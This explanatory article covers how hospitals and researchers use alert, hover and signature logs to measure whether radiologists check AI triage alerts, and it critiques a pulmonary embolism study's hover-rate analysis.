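# Measuring clinicians' engagement with AI alerts: what hover and dwell records show and what they miss

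## What happens between an AI alert and a signed report

Many hospitals run AI software on medical scans alongside the radiologists who read them. When the software detects something urgent, such as a suspected blood clot in the lung, it shows the radiologist an on-screen message called an AI alert. The software also logs the time of each alert and often records whether the radiologist rested the mouse cursor on it, opened it, closed it or signed the report. Researchers use these logs to study how closely clinicians check clinical AI. Much of their method comes from older research on warnings in electronic health records, the software doctors use to order drugs and tests and keep their notes.

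### From the scanner to the signature

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath, the doctor may suspect a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery of the lung, and order a CT scan with contrast dye. The dye makes blood vessels appear bright white, so a clot shows up as a dark gap. A radiologist has to look for that gap across hundreds of cross-sectional images.

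The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive (PACS, or picture archiving and communication system), which passes a copy to the AI. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a set-up in which the copy goes to a cloud server that selects the algorithms, if any, that suit each series of images. The results come back as overlays on the scan and as structured data that the radiologist can pull into the report with a dictation command.

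*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a tool, used across one large hospital system, that processes each scan as it enters the reading queue and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether it shows a clot. If the answer is yes, the scan moves to the top of the queue and a bright orange alert appears in the reading software. The alert previews the image slice where the AI detected the clot, with a heat map over the suspicious region, and the radiologist can open the full scan from it. If the answer is no, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI-triage device" for this kind of software, which picks out scans with time-sensitive findings and moves them up the queue.

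The radiologist then reads the scan, dictates a draft and signs it. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in training) often writes a preliminary report, and a senior radiologist reviews it and signs the final report.

AI results are not always presented as an orange alert with a preview. Commonly, the AI sets a flag on the worklist, the radiologist's list of scans waiting to be read. Some older archives cannot accept such a flag, so Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) built a separate alert for theirs, described in *Automated Notification System That Facilitates AI Triage on a Legacy PACS System*. Other products use a widget, a small window beside the reading software. Aidoc, a vendor of triage software, advertises that a "quick glance" at its widget shows the radiologist which findings to confirm. If so, a radiologist can read the alert without moving the mouse, and the log will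 not record it. AI output can also be drawn as marks on the scan itself, but viewers differ in which formats they support, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, so the same output may be easy to see in one hospital and awkward to find in another.

Some alerts appear only after the radiologist has dictated the report. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes software that compares the dictated report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only when the two disagree. It also recommends that hospitals begin with a "shadow" phase, in which the AI runs in the background without influencing reports. A log from this phase may contain many AI findings that no radiologist had the chance to consider.

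Results can also come too late. In *AI for Radiology*, a primer for practicing radiologists, Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) discuss why an AI result may be missing when the radiologist reads the scan. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reported an average delay of eight minutes in an emergency department using a fracture-detection tool, and suggested that this delay could be the main barrier to using the tool. Even the embolism alerts mostly reached radiologists who already had the scan open. Exposure here therefore means that the alert was on the clinician's screen in time to affect the decision.

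### Why the signature is the cut-off

Nothing a radiologist looks at after signing a report can influence it, unless the report is later corrected, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues count only the alerts that a radiologist hovered over before signing. The signature also carries a name, and the reporting software records its time automatically. Other events are recorded less reliably. At the medical center that Thompson and colleagues studied, staff entered the end time of each scan by hand, and some scans appeared to end after their own reports. The archive there logged when a radiologist closed an exam but not when they opened it.

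When residents write preliminary reports, researchers must choose whether to measure up to the preliminary report or the final signature. Thompson and colleagues measure time to the first preliminary report, which suits a study of speed. The final signature seems better for a study of checking because it belongs to the person responsible for the report, but that person may not have received the alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues address this in their descriptive statistics on alert use by keeping only alerts whose recipient also signed the final report.

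### How a health-record pop-up differs

An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician responds, while a noninterruptive alert lets the clinician keep working without opening it. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built both versions of an alert advising clinicians to consider a particular heart drug for a hospital patient with heart failure. In the interruptive version, a box popped up as the clinician began ordering laboratory tests, with options to order the drug, report a reason against it, or dismiss the box. In the noninterruptive version, a sidebar link opened the same box. Seven of the 12 clinicians in the test did not quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out.

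An alert can be visible without interrupting clinicians, though. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a colored alert at the side of the operating-room screen that the anesthesia team can see without scrolling and doesn't have to respond to. The orange embolism alert is similar because a radiologist can sign the report without interacting with it.

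A pop-up almost always leaves a response in the log because the clinician cannot proceed without one, but a forced click is weak evidence of reading. One clinician in the test told Blecker and colleagues, about frequent pop-ups, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss." When a radiologist leaves a noninterruptive alert alone, the log has no further entry, which could equally mean that they never saw the alert or that they read it at a glance.

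The heart-failure pop-up may also concern something the clinician isn't thinking about. But a radiologist reading a scan for suspected embolism is already looking for the clot and may have found it before the alert arrived.

### The terms, with examples

The software logs a *hover* when the cursor rests on an alert or its preview image, such as a picture of a suspected clot. The *hover rate*, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the engagement rate, is the share of a clinician's alerts that they hovered over before signing the report. A radiologist who receives 100 alerts and hovers over 25 of them before signing has a hover rate of 25%.

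*Alert dwell time* is the time from an alert's appearance on screen to its closing. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* measured something close to it for messages that primary care doctors chose to open. These messages stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds when the doctor did not go straight on to the patient's record. Dwell time includes all the time the alert is open, even if the doctor spends some of it on a phone call.

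A *dismissal* is the closing of an alert for any reason, while an *override* means going ahead against what the alert or the AI output recommends. Some clinicians in the heart-failure test, including those on surgical services, thought that prescribing the drug fell outside their role. They wanted to dismiss the alert for themselves and leave it active for colleagues, which is hardly disagreement. An override can be correct, as when a doctor orders an opioid for a patient whose recorded opioid allergy is not real. A clinician interviewed by Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, explained that such entries often go back to itching. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes more generally that an override is an action and does not by itself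 show inattention or unsafe care.

In radiology, an override can occur without the radiologist interacting with the alert. If the AI flags a clot and the radiologist signs a report of no clot, researchers find the override by comparing the AI's output with the report. The radiologist may have studied the heat map and rejected it, or may never have known the alert existed.

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in clinicians' responses to alerts after they have seen many, especially irrelevant ones. Another clinician in Khan and Schnipper's interviews described warnings of an acetaminophen allergy in patients who had taken the drug six times during their last hospital stay. After enough of these, a doctor may click past a warning that matters. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit in this way.

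*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when one's own judgment would have been better. For example, a trainee who would have recognized a smudge caused by the patient's breathing without the AI might report it as a clot because the AI marked it as one. The bias can also occur when the AI raises no alert, as when a grey indicator leads a reader to miss a clot they would otherwise have caught.

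Fatigue and automation bias call for opposite remedies, but they can leave the same log entry, with no hover recorded. A tired radiologist ignores the orange alert and signs the report, while one who trusts the AI sees the orange and accepts it without opening the preview before signing.

### Five links from alert to correct decision

An alert can fail at several points that are worth separating: it may not be shown, the clinician may not look at it or understand it, it may not change the decision, or the decision may be wrong. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) propose a similar separation for hospital records. They distinguish whether the AI was technically available, whether its output was shown to someone, what that person did, and what happened to the patient. Their list of minimum records has fields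 for whether an alert was displayed and how the person responded, but none for whether the person looked at it or understood it, which ordinary software does not capture.

| Link | What a log can record | What researchers must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Time of the alert, its recipient, sometimes its position on screen | Whether another window covered it |
| Looked at | A hover, a click, an opening | Whether the eyes were where the cursor was; any glance without a hover |
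| Understood | Nothing | All of it, for example from interviews or test cases |
| Changed the decision | The order of alert, draft and signature; sometimes an edit to the draft | What the clinician would have decided without the alert |
| Decision correct | The diagnosis in the report | The patient's true condition, from later scans or independent readers |

Only the first link can be read almost directly from the log, and even there some systems may record that the server sent an alert rather than that it appeared. The fourth link is harder to establish. If a radiologist drafts "no embolism," hovers over the alert and then signs a report of an embolism, the alert probably changed the decision. Without the earlier draft, the record shows only that the radiologist and the AI agreed, which would also happen if both had found the clot separately. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that such records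 make exposure and response observable but do not by themselves establish cause. To establish cause, they recommend combining the records with a suitable study design, such as a randomized trial.

The last link needs a reference standard that is independent of both the radiologist and the AI. Thompson and colleagues used the senior radiologist's final diagnosis, which is reasonable for a study of reporting times. It would be a poor standard for judging whether an alert misled anyone, because the senior radiologist may have seen the same alert.

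A radiologist can also make the right decision when every earlier link has failed, because radiologists can find clots without AI. And the AI can affect care even if nobody looks at the alert. A radiologist may read a scan earlier because the AI moved it to the top of the queue, even if they ignore the orange box. The five links track the alert only as a message, so they leave out the effect of queue order.

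### Who wants the records, and why

Hospitals want to remove alerts that waste time. Khan and Schnipper cite one academic health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for hospital inpatients and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. A high override rate can mean that an alert is broken or that it is unwelcome. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic, wrong medical content and interface problems among the causes. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose that hospitals set an alert budget in advance, such as a number of alerts per clinician per shift, and consider redesigning or withdrawing a system if its alerts keep increasing without a matching increase in clinical action.

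People in the same hospital may judge alerts by different standards. An information systems specialist told Khan and Schnipper that an alert clinicians accept even 20% of the time is a really good one. The clinicians who received the alerts cared more about whether an alert fitted their patient.

Vendors have a commercial reason to show that clinicians use their products, and they often hold the data. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues obtained their records of radiologists' interactions from the AI developer. A designer can also inflate the number of hovers fairly easily by making the alert larger or placing it in the cursor's usual path. Kirchhoff and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that develops diagnostic software, consider payment tied to measured outcomes acceptable only where the measures are protected against gaming.

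Researchers mostly want to know whether radiologists really check the AI's output. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies of triage AI have tended to emphasize time and workflow, but a faster report could come from a careful reader or a careless one. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, the radiologist remains liable for the final decision. That arrangement makes sense only if the radiologist can catch the AI's mistakes. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at a Brisbane hospital before, during and after the system's introduction, and found that some clinicians had come to use it as a secondary safety check. A radiologist who reads the scan first and consults the AI last is checking more independently than one who starts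 from the heat map. Both sign the same kind of report, so the order in which the log records drafting and hovering may be one of the few traces of the difference.

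## Deciding what to log and joining the records

Hospitals record the path from alert to signature in separate systems. The AI vendor's software usually logs the alert, the viewer logs the opening of the scan, and the reporting system logs the signature. Researchers have to join these records, and how they do so can change the hover rate as much as a real change in radiologists' behavior would.

### Where the records come from

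An electronic health record typically keeps a table of its own alerts, with one row for each time a rule fires. The row records the patient, the rule, the clinician, the button they pressed and any reason they gave for overriding the alert. The broader audit log records who opened or changed which part of a chart and when, often to the second, so it can show that a doctor went straight from a drug warning to the patient's blood tests.

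Hospitals keep audit logs mainly for security, and the codes in them can be obscure. Researchers can decode them by creating a fictitious patient, having a doctor open an alert and work through the chart, and then finding the matching log entries. The logs also tend to record what users did but not what their screens showed. A researcher who wants to know how many other messages were waiting when an alert arrived has to reconstruct the inbox from every earlier arrival and deletion. Some hospitals delete their logs after a limited time, so it helps to arrange the download before a study begins.

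None of this helps much with the embolism alert, which may never pass through the health record, so researchers need the AI vendor's own usage records. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues obtained vendor records that include whether the radiologist accessed each alert, and the interaction's type, start time and length in minutes. They also include when the radiologist opened the scan, began the draft and signed.

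A vendor's records cover only what its software handled. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a study of two embolism tools from Aidoc, the vendor supplied a yes-or-no result for every exam the software processed. A scan that never reached the AI would have no row in such a dataset. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had AI predictions for 53,880 of the 62,915 scans taken after the rollout. Treating the other 9,035 as scans the AI had cleared would be a mistake.

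The image archive and its viewer can record who opened or closed a scan. These records are the natural source for when reading started, but they may include idle time because a scan can stay open with no one at the desk. The reporting system stores the draft, the final text and the signature, but usually no record of the alert itself. If it saves each version of the draft, researchers can compare the wording before and after an alert.

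### How software registers a hover

The computer tracks the cursor's position many times a second, and the alert software checks whether the cursor is over the alert or its preview. When the cursor enters that area, the software starts a timer. Once the cursor has stayed there for a minimum time, the software logs a hover event; it discards shorter visits. The hover ends when the cursor leaves.

Suppose a radiologist's cursor visits a preview five times, for 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 4 seconds. With no minimum time, the log records five hovers. A minimum of half a second leaves three, and a minimum of two seconds leaves one. The hover rate would be the same each time, because it counts an alert once however often the cursor returns. The minimum does affect the rate when the cursor visits an alert only briefly. If the cursor crosses an alert once, for 0.3 seconds on its way to a menu, the alert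 counts as hovered over with no minimum and as ignored with a minimum of half a second.

The minimum hover time can also affect recorded durations. Some designs might start timing when the cursor enters the alert, and others only once the minimum has passed. With a half-second minimum, the same two-second hover would be recorded as 2 seconds in one log and 1.5 in the other. When an alert appears under a resting cursor, some software may record a hover immediately, and other software only once the mouse moves. Radiologists who rely on keyboard shortcuts or the buttons on a dictation microphone will produce fewer hovers for the same amount of looking.

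These details matter more because they can change when vendors update their products. The platform that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied became more deeply integrated with the reading queue and the image viewer during the study period, so a trend in hovering could come partly from the software. The safest approach is to store the raw entry and exit times of every cursor visit, with the software version, so that researchers can later apply one threshold to the whole period.

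### What the standards cover

Hover data would be easier to compare across hospitals if every vendor logged the same events in the same format. Radiology has logging standards, but they mostly serve workflow management and security.

The closest fit is *Standardized Operational Log of Events (SOLE)* (2023), a profile for tracking the work of an imaging department. It was published by Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), whose profiles explain how to use existing technical standards for a particular job. SOLE's baseline events include opening a study for reporting, dictating the report and approving (signing) it. Another event marks the end of a processing step such as computer-aided detection, and could serve as the time when the AI finished. The baseline list has no event for showing an AI alert, hovering over it or dismissing it. Hospitals can add local events, although IHE notes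 that other systems are less likely to recognize them.

A log can also comply with SOLE without showing which radiologist opened a scan, because the profile requires a physician's identity for the signature but makes it optional for the opening of a study. Messages can also be lost, because SOLE relies on syslog, a common network logging protocol that does not guarantee delivery. IHE describes such losses as quite rare, but when a hover message is lost, the log looks the same as if the radiologist had never hovered.

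The profile is still in trial implementation. In November 2024, IHE's radiology committee wrote in its status sheet, "Someone needs to care enough about this to move it forward." Lindop, Tenenholtz and colleagues had earlier proposed adapting the profile to AI in *Enhanced SOLE for AI*, pointing out that there was no unified way to log actions across distributed AI applications. IHE's *SOLE for ITI* dates their proposal to the 2022–2023 development cycle. It received six points in the IHE members' vote, three fewer than the lowest-scoring of the four proposals that advanced. Even if it had advanced, it might not have produced a standard hover event, because its stated concerns were sizing computer resources and tracing system failures.

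For security logs, IHE's *Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA) Profile* has reached its final text. It covers authenticating machines and users, logging events and encryption. IHE's *Audit Trail and Node Authentication* describes a radiology option that lets a hospital combine records of user activity from several imaging and information systems, which could help a researcher work out who was logged in at which workstation.

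DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, defines its own audit messages. According to DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), they are meant to let administrators verify that people use health data as the hospital's security rules require, and this purpose limits their detail. When someone views images, the message identifies the study but not the individual images, as DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2025) specifies. If an AI tool saves its marked-up slices as an extra series within the patient's study, a radiologist who examines that series closely could leave the same audit message as one who opens the study but never looks at the series.

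Work on a standard for recording explicit verdicts is further along than work on one for recording attention. Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* that users must validate AI findings and that systems must record the validation. IHE (2025) has published, for trial use, a supplement on assessing AI results, which may make the records from rejection buttons more uniform.

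### An invented log of one scan

In the invented log below, a radiologist opens a scan for a suspected embolism, and the AI alert appears 96 seconds later. The last column gives the same times with the seconds dropped.

| Event | Time | Likely source | Stored in whole minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan opened | 14:04:30 | Image viewer | 14:04 |
| Alert shown | 14:06:06 | AI vendor | 14:06 |
| Hover begins | 14:06:40 | AI vendor | 14:06 |
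| Hover ends | 14:06:42 | AI vendor | 14:06 |
| Draft begun | 14:07:15 | Reporting system | 14:07 |
| Report signed | 14:19:00 | Reporting system | 14:19 |

The alert appeared 12 minutes and 54 seconds before the signature, so the radiologist was exposed to it. The reaction time is the interval from the alert's appearance to the start of the hover:

14:06:40 − 14:06:06 = 34 seconds

The hover duration is the interval from the start of the hover to its end:

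14:06:42 − 14:06:40 = 2 seconds

The first figure may overstate the radiologist's reaction time, since they may have read the alert well before moving the mouse. The radiologist began the draft 33 seconds after the hover ended, so the preview could have influenced it. But they had the scan open for 96 seconds before the alert arrived and may have found the clot by then.

The log loses most of this timing detail if the software drops the seconds from each timestamp. The alert and both ends of the hover then fall at 14:06, so the reaction time and the hover duration both become zero. If the software instead rounds to the nearest minute, the hover moves to 14:07 and the reaction time becomes one minute. The draft also falls at 14:07, so the log no longer shows whether the hover or the draft came first.

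Dropping the seconds from timestamps does not necessarily distort the average over many hovers. If hovers begin at random points within the minute, about one in 30 two-second hovers will cross a minute boundary and be logged as a full minute. The rest will be logged as zero, so the average is still about two seconds. Individual durations, however, are too inaccurate to use. A two-second hover from 14:06:59 to 14:07:01 is logged as one minute, while a 57-second hover from 14:06:01 to 14:06:58 is logged as zero.

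Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report a hover duration of exactly one minute across their 148 radiologists, with a standard deviation of zero. If the vendor's software had dropped the seconds, the durations would have been a mix of zeros and ones, so it probably rounded each duration up or stored one minute as the smallest possible value. Either way, the figure doesn't show how long anyone looked.

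Logging formats can record time more precisely than this. A sample audit message in DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2026) gives the time to the second. IHE's sample SOLE event gives the time to the minute on its outer envelope and to the millisecond inside the message. A researcher who exported only the envelope would lose the seconds.

Now suppose the alert appears at 14:21:00, two minutes after the signature. The radiologist was not exposed to it when making this decision, so a hover at 14:21:30 does not count for this decision. The scan should stay in the dataset with exposure marked "no" and the reaction time and hover fields left blank. A zero in the hover field would misrepresent a late alert as one the radiologist failed to look at. If the radiologist corrects the report at 14:40:00, the correction is a second decision with its own cut-off, and the alert arrived in time for that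 one.

An alert that appears five seconds before the signature meets the definition of exposure, but hardly anyone could read it, reopen the scan and reconsider in that time. Researchers could require a minimum interval, such as 30 seconds, and check whether their results change without it.

### Choosing the denominator

The main choice in computing a hover rate is which alerts to count in the denominator. Suppose an AI server sends 100 alerts, and 80 appear on a screen. Of those 80, 60 appear before the report is signed, and for 50 of those 60, the person who received the alert also signed the report. These radiologists hovered over 15 of the 50 alerts before signing, and nobody else hovered over any alerts.

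| Alerts in the denominator | Number | Hover rate | What else affects the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 15% | Failed and late deliveries |
| Shown | 80 | 19% | Late deliveries |
| Shown before signing | 60 | 25% | Alerts that went to someone other than the signer |
| Shown before signing to the person who signed | 50 | 30% | Which scans this rule leaves out |

The radiologists behaved identically in every row. The last denominator seems best for measuring whether they check the AI's output, because it includes only people who had both the alert and the responsibility. A hospital deciding whether to renew a contract may reasonably prefer the first, since an alert that never reaches a screen is also a product failure. Publishing all four counts would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

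Data from a Swiss network suggest how much a radiologist's viewing rate can depend on which AI results are counted. In the 2025 meeting bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, Antonopoulos described an analysis of nearly 400,000 AI-processed studies from the 20 centers of the 3R Swiss Imaging Network, collected between January 2021 and June 2025. Some 91% of the network's radiologists had used AI tools, but only one in five AI results was available before reporting. If that share applies to the whole dataset, roughly 80,000 results were available in time and 320,000 were not. A radiologist with this mix who looked at every timely result and no late ones would have a viewing rate of 20% if all results were counted, and 100% if only the timely ones were.

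The one-in-five figure may not come from time stamps, because Antonopoulos gives it alongside the answers to a survey in which many radiologists asked for faster AI computation. It is also an average over very different tools. Trauma X-rays made up 37% of the AI activity, and the network also used AI on breast, chest and brain images and on MRI scans of the knee and spine. Results for a single X-ray might well arrive sooner than results for a large MRI scan. If so, each tool needs its own exposure rate.

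Even a timely result can be inconvenient to reach. AuntMinnieEurope's *The five-year experiment* reports that AI built fully into the network's workflow shortened knee MRI reporting, while partial integration, which meant extra clicks or a separate image series, brought no benefit or made reporting slower. A result can be in the archive without ever appearing on the radiologist's screen, so "available before reporting" and "shown before signing" would be different denominators in a study of hovering.

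At the other extreme, *Multi-Site Real-World Performance* states that AI outputs were available for every case at the time of interpretation. A hover rate per AI result from that setting would not be comparable to one from the Swiss network, even if the radiologists were equally attentive.

Some usage figures count users without measuring anything they did. A case study hosted by Aidoc, about a large academic radiology department, defines an active user as anyone who received a prioritization alert. By this definition, active users grew from more than 50 to more than 150 between January and June 2021. The department was expanding its AI at the time. Over 30 months, it went from two AI modules, each looking for a different condition, to nine, and from 1,687 analyzed cases a month to 18,307. As a system sends more alerts to more parts of a hospital, more people receive at least one, so the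 count could triple without anybody opening an alert. The count is a reasonable measure of how far a rollout has spread, but it measures exposure to alerts, or possibly only their delivery, rather than engagement.

### Matching scans, clocks and people

To join the records of one scan, researchers need an identifier that every system shares. The accession number, which a radiology department assigns to an imaging order, usually works better than the patient's number. Hospitals sometimes register an injured patient under a temporary identity and correct it later, so a join on patient numbers could lose some of the emergency scans for which AI alerts matter most. SOLE has a separate event for moving a study from one patient number to another. For privacy, it leaves the patient's identity out of most events but keeps the exam and accession numbers.

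Clocks are harder to match. In the invented log, the reaction time and the hover duration are each calculated from two readings of the vendor's clock, so they would be correct even if that clock were an hour off. The order of hover and draft depends on two different clocks. If the vendor's clock runs 45 seconds slow, the hover logged at 14:06:40 really began at 14:07:25, ten seconds after the draft, and the clinician would wrongly appear to have looked before writing.

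IHE requires every system that reports SOLE events to use a consistent time source, but phones are a known problem. Mobile networks may keep a time that differs from Coordinated Universal Time, the world standard, by 10 to 20 seconds. An error of that size would not reverse the order of the events in the example, which are 33 seconds apart, but it could reverse events that are closer together. Cloud servers may also log in universal time while the hospital logs in local time, which produces whole-hour errors that change with daylight saving time. Researchers can estimate the offset by sending test scans through the system and comparing when different logs record the same event. Impossible sequences, such as a hover logged before its own alert, are a useful warning sign.

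A login identifies an account, not necessarily the person at the keyboard. If one radiologist leaves a shared workstation logged in and a colleague takes over, the log records the colleague's hovers under the first radiologist's name. Comparing the viewer login with the dictation login and the signature will catch some of these cases. One person can also appear under several identities. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to match people across hospital, vendor and national records, and found that 889 combinations of name and identifier represented 843 radiologists. Without this matching, some radiologists' alerts would have been split between two apparent people, each with a less reliable hover rate.

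Trainees create a similar problem even when everyone uses their own account. Suppose that in the invented log a resident opened the scan, hovered and wrote the draft, and an attending (the senior radiologist) signed at 14:19:00. The hover was the resident's. The attending was exposed only if the alert also appeared on their screen, so the log needs a separate record of exposure for each reader. Keeping only alerts whose recipient signed, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do, avoids crediting the attending with the resident's hover. But it removes many scans that two people read, and the rate for the remaining scans may be of little use for understanding supervision in a teaching hospital.

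The same finding can also reach one radiologist twice, on a phone and on a desktop. If the log treats these as separate alerts, a radiologist who hovers over the desktop alert and doesn't touch the phone has a hover rate of 50% for a finding they looked at. Touchscreens normally have no cursor, so phone alerts lower the hover rate no matter how carefully people read them. A sensible rule is to group alerts by scan, finding and recipient, start exposure at the earliest appearance before signing, and record taps and hovers separately.

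The rule for merging duplicate alerts has to take the finding into account. Aidoc's case study describes a department where, at an advanced stage of the rollout, two or more AI modules analyzed over 18% of monthly studies. One head scan might produce two alerts, one for a blocked artery and one for bleeding. If these were merged as duplicates, a hover over the first would be recorded as engagement with both, even if nobody opened the second.

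## Counting hovers: the pulmonary embolism study

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues posted their embolism study as a working paper in January 2026. They sorted radiologists by how often they hovered over AI alerts and compared how often each group agreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists with middling hover rates agreed most, and those who hovered least or most agreed about ten percentage points less often. The paper suggests that radiologists at the two extremes disagree with the AI in different ways. Its tables are detailed enough to check how well the data support this, but some of the figures are inconsistent with each other.

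### The scans and the records

The study covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, taken between May 2012 and August 2024 at eight sites of one academic health system. A total of 389 radiologists signed the reports. The three largest sites produced 75% of the scans and began using the AI in August and September 2019. The other five followed between July 2020 and July 2022. The study excludes clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, because identifying them would have meant going through every chest CT.

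Besides the vendor's log, the authors used hospital records for the scans, reports and patient outcomes, and national registries for each radiologist's gender and year of graduation. They ran language-processing software over the reports to learn what the radiologists had concluded.

That software's mistakes would look like disagreements between radiologist and AI. If the software misread 1% of the reports on scans that the AI had cleared, it would create about 480 false disagreements, more than half of the roughly 850 that the authors counted. This problem affects the hover analysis less because that analysis covers scans that the AI flagged, where disagreement is much more common.

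On average, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the AI flagged and reported no clot in 97% of those it cleared. The share of flags they rejected fell from nearly 30% in the first year after the rollout began to about 12% by the second year, then stayed fairly steady. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Yearly hover rates might help separate these explanations, but the paper uses a single rate for each radiologist over the whole period.

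The authors also report stable reading speed and no change in mortality. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours after. The mortality claim is harder to accept, because deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients. That difference of 0.79 percentage points has a standard error of 0.15, so it is too large to be chance. One-year mortality barely changed. The AI may not have caused the rise in 30-day deaths, since the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75% and the later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic.

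### What counted as engagement

The comparison of hover groups counted any logged hover before signing as engagement and included only positive embolism notifications in the denominator. Every recorded duration is one minute, so a brief pass of the cursor counted as much as a careful look. The hover records also can't establish whether anyone looked at the preview, which requires eye tracking.

The paper's descriptive figures on alert use cover 148 radiologists. Their median hover rate was 32%, and the middle half had rates between 21% and 45%.

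In 99.7% of cases, the median radiologist opened the scan before the alert arrived. Radiologists typically began the draft within a minute of opening the scan, perhaps because the software starts one automatically, and reacted to the alert after about four minutes. So the alert mostly served as a second opinion, and moving the scan up the queue could have made little difference. Queue order can matter elsewhere, as in a study, summarized by Aidoc, of software that detects bleeding in the brain. When the AI reordered the list, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones about 15.

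### Agreement across the hover groups

The authors divided 153 radiologists into quarters by hover rate and averaged the agreement rates within each quarter, giving every radiologist equal weight.

| Hover group | Radiologists | Average hover rate | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot | Agreement when the AI found no clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39 | 8.3% | 80.9% | 97.2% |
| Second | 38 | 17.8% | 87.7% | 96.0% |
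| Third | 38 | 26.3% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Highest | 38 | 44.5% | 80.8% | 96.5% |

An F test compares the gaps between group averages with the spread among individuals within each group. For scans with a flag, gaps at least as large as those observed would appear about 3% of the time if the groups did not really differ (F = 3.10, p = 0.029). For scans without a flag, the differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.661). The authors also fitted a straight line to agreement on flagged scans and found no trend, with a slope of −0.03 points of agreement per percentage point of hovering (p = 0.840). This does not conflict with the F test, because a straight line would miss a rise followed by a fall.

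The F test asks only whether the four averages differ somewhere, and does not test for a peak in the middle. The published numbers allow a rough check of the peak itself. If the authors used the ordinary version of the test, an F of 3.10 implies that individual radiologists' agreement rates had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points within each group. Then:

standard error of a group's average ≈ 18 ÷ √38 ≈ 3 points

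Each average in the table is therefore uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the third group's true agreement rate might be 86% and the highest group's 85%. The gap between these two groups is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level after Tukey's test, the standard correction for comparing all six pairs of groups.

### Two ways of disagreeing, or something else

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the behavior of the lowest group "passive bypass" and suggest that these radiologists rely on their own judgment and skip the alerts. They suggest that the highest group may practice "active vetting", opening the preview often and finding reasons to reject the AI's errors. The third group, in their view, may have reached a "sweet spot", using the preview for confirmation without scrutinizing every flag.

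The active vetting explanation is plausible, and the vendor's log could test it. If it is correct, radiologists in the highest group should reject flags mainly after hovering over them, and most of those rejected flags should be false. The paper reports neither figure. It gives averages for each radiologist, which are also consistent with several other explanations.

Disagreement could cause the hover. A radiologist who has found no clot on the scan sees an orange alert and opens the preview to find out what the AI marked. One who has already found the clot has less reason to look. Radiologists who receive more dubious flags would then hover more and disagree more, even if the preview never changed anyone's mind. Since radiologists nearly always had the scan open before the alert came, this seems at least as likely as the paper's explanation.

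Some radiologists may have received more dubious flags than others. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot ranged from 6.9% to 11.3% across the eight sites, so radiologists at different sites saw different patients. But the paper contains some evidence against a simple case-mix explanation for the ten-point gap between hover groups. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, and the rates for emergency and other patients differed by just over one point. Differences of that size could hardly produce the gap. The difficulty of reading the flagged scans could still matter, but the authors did not measure it.

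Habit, such as a preference for keyboard shortcuts, could affect the hover rate without affecting the diagnosis. Habits can also differ by workplace. About 20 radiologists read all the scans at each of three sites, while 252 read scans at the largest. If two sites have different screen layouts and reporting customs, their radiologists might fall into different hover groups.

Time is a more serious problem, because rejections of flags fell by more than half between the first and second years and the vendor changed the interface during the study. The average radiologist was active for only 1.7 years of the AI period, so someone who worked mainly in 2019 and 2020 would have a low agreement rate and a hover rate that reflects the early interface. If some of these early radiologists hovered over alerts unusually often and others unusually rarely, they would fall into the highest and lowest hover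 groups and lower the agreement rates there. Comparing radiologists within the same year and software version would show whether the peak remains.

Gender could also contribute, since women accepted 88.4% of flags and men 82.0% (p = 0.037). If the third group includes more women, part of its high agreement is unrelated to hovering.

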